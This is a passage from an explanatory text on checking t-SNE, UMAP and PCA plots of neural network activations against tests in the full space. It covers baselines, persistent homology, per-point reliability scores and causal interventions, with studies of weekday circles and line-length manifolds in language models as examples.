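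The result for device speed was less certain. In B3-POST, signals from slower devices seemed to lie nearer the centre of the plot, though many from faster devices did too. OUT-POST showed no such pattern. Predictors trained on B1-PRE and OUT-POST failed to estimate speed, which is consistent with the OUT-POST plot. Tuononen and colleagues didn't train a speed predictor on B3-POST, the one layer where a pattern had seemed to appear, and they say the possible pattern needs a proper quantitative analysis.

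## Testing in the full space what a plot suggests

Tuononen and colleagues could rely on some of what they saw in the DeepRx plots because they had also run calculations that might have contradicted it. Most patterns in a plot can be tested this way. The test uses the original activations, so t-SNE and UMAP don't affect its result, and a researcher can write down beforehand which result would count against the pattern.

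| Pattern in the plot | Test in the full space | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Two points lie side by side | List each point's nearest neighbours with their distances | The other point is far down the list, or hardly closer than a typical point |
| The points form separate groups | Cluster the activations, then report the silhouette score and a classifier's accuracy on held-out points | The groups don't reappear, or random data without groups score as well |
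| A gap divides two groups | Count the neighbours that points on one side have on the other | Many neighbours lie across the gap, as they do at a tear |
| One group is farther away than another | Compute the distances between the groups | The distances are nearly equal or in a different order |
| One group is tighter than another | Compute the average distance within each group | The averages are similar |
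| The points form a loop | Compute persistent homology | The loop exists only over a narrow range of scales |
| A point is an outlier | Compare the distance to its kth nearest neighbour with that of other points | The distance is ordinary |
| A property shows no pattern | Train a classifier or predictor for the property | It succeeds on held-out points |

### What to compare a score with

An algorithm set to find two clusters will return two whatever the data look like, and they will usually have a positive silhouette score. The score is therefore informative only when compared with scores from data that lack the pattern.

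The easiest comparison is with shuffled labels. If a classifier does no better with the real labels, the activations show no usable relation to the property. But shuffling the labels doesn't move the points, so it can't test whether they form groups.

One can shuffle each coordinate separately across the points and compare the result with the original data. Each unit keeps its range of values, but the units no longer vary together. A difference between the two is only weak evidence of clusters. The units of a network are strongly correlated, so almost any set of activations will look more structured than its shuffled version, even if it has no clusters.

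A stricter comparison uses random points from a single Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the activations. These points spread out in the same directions as the activations but form only one group. The researcher applies the whole procedure to them, including any scaling, PCA and t-SNE. If the random points also form islands in the plot, the islands in the original plot are not evidence of groups.

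The points that suggested a pattern are a poor test of it, because a large dataset contains many coincidences and exploring a plot is likely to turn some up. It is safer to explore one half of the data and keep the other half for testing.

### Two islands of true and false statements

In this invented example, a researcher gives a language model 2,000 statements, half of them true, on 20 topics and records a 2,000-dimensional activation for each. At a perplexity of 30, t-SNE plots the activations as two islands of equal size, with 97% true statements in one and 97% false statements in the other. In the full space, the activations form two clusters with centres 20 apart and a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, like the two Gaussian clusters used earlier.

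The plot suggests that the activations form two groups, that the groups correspond to truth, and that the groups are far apart. Each claim needs a separate test.

The researcher first checks each statement's ten nearest neighbours in the full space. On average, 94% of them have the same truth value as the statement, compared with about 50% when the labels are shuffled. Almost no statement has a neighbour in the other island, so the gap between the islands isn't a tear made by the plot.

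The next test uses k-means, an algorithm that splits points into a chosen number of groups around their averages. With two groups, it finds the same islands in the activations, with a silhouette score of about 0.05. Comparing this score only with that of data with shuffled coordinates, which is close to 0, would overstate the evidence for islands, because random points from the matched Gaussian score 0.03. The Gaussian is stretched along the line between the two centres, and cutting a long cloud in half gives two groups with different averages.

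But the Gaussian has no gap in the middle. To check for one, the researcher uses half of the statements to find the line through the two centres, then projects the other half onto it. The activations form two peaks with almost nothing between them, while the Gaussian forms a single peak. This is much stronger evidence for the first claim than the difference between 0.05 and 0.03.

To test the second claim, the researcher trains a linear classifier on 15 topics and tests it on the other five, where it classifies 97% of the statements correctly. Test statements chosen at random from all topics would have been easier, since the classifier would already have seen statements about the same things. An accuracy near 50% on the new topics would have meant that the islands depended on something specific to the first 15.

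The islands may reflect something other than truth even if the classifier reaches 97% accuracy. If most of the false statements contain "not", the classifier may have learned to detect negation. To test this, the researcher can write true statements with "not" and false ones without it, then apply the same classifier without retraining. If its accuracy falls far below 50%, it was detecting negation.

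The third claim, that true and false statements are far apart in the model's representations, fails. Two statements from the same island are typically 63 apart, and two from different islands are typically 66 apart. The difference between the groups is still real, because their centres are 20 apart, while random halves of the statements have centres only about 2 apart. The researcher can still report a direction that separates true from false statements on these topics.

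Finally, the researcher repeats the plot with ten random seeds, with perplexities of 10, 30 and 100, and with random samples of 80% of the statements. The researcher compares which statements share an island in each plot, because the islands' positions can change freely. If the islands appear at only one perplexity, the researcher was lucky to have chosen it, but the full-space results still hold because they don't depend on perplexity.

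Stable islands alone prove little, because the impostor datasets of Bergam and colleagues would produce them too. New statements are a better test than new seeds, because a new seed changes only the algorithm's starting point.

### Loops and persistent homology

A ring of points in a plot may be a real loop in the data or an artifact, like the ring t-SNE drew around the tight group in Wattenberg and colleagues' nested clusters. De Bodt and colleagues suggest checking loops with persistent homology, a method from topology that describes the shape of a set of points at every scale.

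The calculation links every two points that are less than a distance ε apart and raises ε gradually from zero. The points start out separate and join into larger and larger components as ε grows, and the links may close into a ring with a hole in the middle. Any set of points that are all linked to one another counts as filled in, so the hole disappears once ε is large enough for links to reach across it. The method records the values of ε at which each component and hole appears and disappears. A hole that lasts over a wide range of ε suggests a real loop, while noise usually produces holes that last over only a narrow range.

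Seven points spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, one for each day of the week, are each 0.87 from their neighbours, so they form seven separate components until ε reaches 0.87. A hole then appears and lasts until ε reaches 1.95. If points were packed densely around the circle, the hole would appear almost at once and last until ε was about 1.73. The value of ε at which the hole appears can therefore distinguish a continuous ring from separate clusters arranged in a ring.

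Noise in many dimensions can hide a loop from this test. If noise adds 100 to each squared distance between the seven points, the hole lasts only from 10.04 to 10.19. Averaging many activations for each day, or keeping only a few principal components, reduces the noise, but the researcher must then treat the random comparison data the same way.

Persistent homology can also test clusters. *HOLE* (Athreya and Rosen, 2025) applies it to the layers of trained classifiers to find the scales at which classes form, merge and separate. HOLE tracks only connected components, not loops, so it could check whether the two islands of statements are separate but not whether the weekdays form a ring. It doesn't need a projection to two dimensions, but the distances it uses still become more alike as the number of dimensions grows.

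### Finding the doubtful points

Several methods score each point of a plot separately. Xia, Lee and Li (2024), in *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings*, make two lists of plotted distances for each cell. The first list gives the distances to the cell's neighbours in the plot, ordered from nearest to farthest. The second gives the plotted distances to its neighbours in the original data, ordered from nearest to farthest in that data. The cell's reliability score is the correlation between the two lists, which equals 1 if the plot has kept the order exactly.

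scDEED then shuffles each gene's values across the cells, makes a new plot and computes the scores again. A cell in the original plot is "dubious" if its score is at or below the 5th percentile of these scores, and "trustworthy" if it is at or above the 95th.

Xia, Lee and Li tried this on a published t-SNE plot of 24,985 cells from hydra, made with a perplexity of 40. scDEED marked 4.77% of the cells as dubious, mostly in small clusters. One type of nerve cell appeared as two islands that weren't next to each other, one of them made up of dubious cells. Gene activity in the two islands was almost the same, so the split was probably false. At a perplexity of 230, which gave the fewest dubious cells, the islands merged and the dubious share fell to 0.51%.

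By then 99.1% of the cells counted as trustworthy, but this result is weaker than it sounds. The default neighbourhood is half the dataset, or more than 12,000 cells here, so a cell's ten nearest neighbours have little influence on its score. The score also only has to be higher than scores from data in which the genes no longer vary together.

*MEDAL* (Chang, Zikry and Allen, 2026) uses reconstruction error instead. It trains one neural network to reproduce each point's position in an existing plot, and a second to rebuild the original vector from that position. A large error means the position holds little information about the point. The first network also accepts new points, so one can choose settings by the error on points that weren't used to make the plot.

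On the hydra data, MEDAL selected 499 as the best perplexity, more than twice scDEED's choice, but both methods identified nematocytes (stinging cells) and male germline cells among the doubtful cells. Because the methods measure such different things, this overlap is a good reason to look at those cells first.

Chang and colleagues warn that MEDAL inherits the faults of the plot it copies, including any spurious structure. A small error also doesn't guarantee correct distances, as the oversized Americas in Nazari and colleagues' map showed. In activations, directions with little variance contribute little to the error. If the distinction between true and false statements lies along such a direction, a plot could lose it completely while the average error hardly changed.

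Related tools try to explain a point's position in the plot. *FADEx* (Meneses, Ortigossa and colleagues, 2026) estimates how the plot stretches the area around each point and which input coordinates affect the point's position most. *MEDALLION* (Jung, He and colleagues, 2026) does something similar with a network trained as in MEDAL. In one example, two handwritten 1s landed near the 2s, and the pixels that contributed most to their position were typical of a 2. The coordinates of an activation are units, which are harder to interpret than pixels. Jung and colleagues also warn against reading such results as causes.

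### Patterns that the model doesn't use

A direction that separates true from false statements may pass every test in the full space even if the model doesn't use it. A classifier can pick up information in an activation that no later layer uses. To show that the model uses a pattern, a researcher has to change the activation and see whether the output changes as predicted.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, did this for the days of the week and the months of the year. They first grouped SAE directions by cosine similarity and rebuilt activations from one group at a time. PCA plots of the rebuilt activations showed the days and months in order around a circle in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. The circle usually appeared in the second and third components, because the first reflected how strongly the features were active.

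They then gave three models problems such as "Two days from Monday is", with 49 prompts for days and 144 for months.

| Model | Correct answers, days (of 49) | Correct answers, months (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Guessing would give about 7 and 12 correct answers, so GPT-2 can't do the task even though it has the circles. A reader who saw only the PCA plots might have concluded that GPT-2 could calculate with dates.

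Engels and colleagues tested whether Mistral and Llama use the circle to produce their answers. They took the activation at the word for the day, reduced it to five principal components and fitted a linear map from these to a circle. They then moved the activation to another day's position on the circle, and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts. If the model uses the circle, its answer should change to match the new day.

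They did this for every prompt with each of the other days or months, 294 times for days and 1,584 times for months. In the early layers, changing the circle had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about that other day.

Moving the activation around the circle found through the SAE also shifted the model toward the new answer. At layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer's logit (the score the model converts into a probability) was on average 2.01 higher than the original answer's, compared with 2.58 higher for the circle fitted to the prompts. The circle is therefore unlikely to be just a product of fitting a map to a few prompts.

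The experiment shows that these models read the day or month named in the prompt from the circle, but not that they find the answer by moving around it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama uses ordinary addition for such problems. Asked for the month four months after March, it represents the sum 3 + 4 = 7 and then turns 7 into a month. Directions learned from plain addition can steer its answers about months, weekdays and hours, and they follow a base-10 system instead of cycles of 12, 7 or 24. The two findings are compatible if the model reads the month from a circle and does the sum elsewhere.

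Engels and colleagues found that in Mistral, "very early" on a day shifted the activation towards the previous day and "very late" shifted it towards the next. They took this as a sign that the circle of days represents continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested that interpretation in *Spokes, not a Ring*, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B.

They recorded activations for sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", with 22 times of day and all seven days. Almost all the variation between times (99.8%) lay outside the plane of the circle. The time of day shifted the activation along the circle by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

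An intervention led to the same conclusion. Gupta and colleagues used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation along the circle towards the next or previous day. This hardly changed the hour that the model predicted. When they moved the activation equally far along the direction that distinguished late from early, which lies outside the circle's plane, the prediction shifted by one to two hours. The model therefore represents the time of day outside that plane.

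They also moved activations around the circle in equal steps at layer 2. The output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between, as expected from seven separate states. When they did the same at layer 28, the output changed more smoothly, so an intervention close to the output can make a representation look more continuous than it is. In tens of thousands of web excerpts ending in the name of a day, the activations formed seven clusters with empty space between them.

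A model's count of the characters in a line may be the clearest case for a continuous curve. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line in text of fixed width. The model receives tokens, not letters, so it has to work out how many characters the current line contains. Gurnee and colleagues found that the count lies along a curved, low-dimensional manifold, and that each feature in a family of SAE features covers part of it. They compare these features to place cells, neurons that each fire when an animal is in a particular location.

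A plot showing such a curve wouldn't explain why the model breaks a line where it does. The stronger part of the study traces how the model uses the curve. The model adds up the lengths of the tokens to reach a position on the curve, and attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between tokens, then "twist" the curve before the model makes its prediction. The study covers only one model. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up on other models, concludes that a model's size doesn't by itself determine how well it places line breaks.

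### Making a plot that doesn't invite misreading

De Bodt and colleagues advise against using a two-dimensional plot as input for any further calculation, such as clustering, classification or regression, because the plot's distortions would carry over into the results. They colour their own figure of the Wikipedia paragraphs by clusters found in the UMAP plot, but state in the caption that these clusters only annotate the picture. They are more open to clustering in five or ten UMAP dimensions, though they say this needs more validation. The unstable clusters that Tuononen and colleagues found are a reason to wait for that validation.

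Another recommendation is to remove the tick marks from the axes of t-SNE and UMAP plots, because ticks suggest that a reader can measure distances. Labels such as "t-SNE 1" can also be removed, but on a PCA plot the labels should give each component's share of the variance.

If a plot matters to a paper's argument, the paper should also report how well the plot preserves the data, for example as the share of nearest neighbours it keeps. Readers who know that a UMAP plot kept 8% of them will be less inclined to draw conclusions from two dots being adjacent. De Bodt and colleagues also want papers to state the software version and settings, the range of settings tried, and which later analyses the plot prompted. These details would reveal some of the hand-tuning that Jeon and colleagues heard about in their interviews.

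### Keeping plots or dropping them

De Bodt and colleagues compare plots to microscopes and telescopes, which reveal things nobody had thought to look for. They also argue that plots make research more transparent, because few readers will download a dataset and explore it, but anyone can examine a figure and question what the paper says about it. Critics such as Chari and Pachter object that people can't tell which parts of a plot come from the data.

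The argument from discovery is particularly strong for neural networks, because a false lead does little harm as long as someone tests it. A researcher with access to the model can write new inputs, record their activations and intervene on them within hours, while a biologist may need months to test an idea about a cell type.

Transparency is a weaker argument for publishing a plot, because a reader can see two islands in it but can't tell whether they are 5% or 500% farther apart than the points within them. Publishing the activations, or at least each point's nearest neighbours and their distances, would let readers check, and they could then use the plot to find points to look up in those data.

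Dropping plots would also remove a good way to catch wrong labels and duplicated inputs, which a researcher may not think to test for. But the critics are right that plots influence which ideas people pursue. For example, the PCA plot of Lampinen and colleagues' network gives no reason to test for the hard feature. Researchers also need hypotheses from other sources, such as the model's task or its mistakes.
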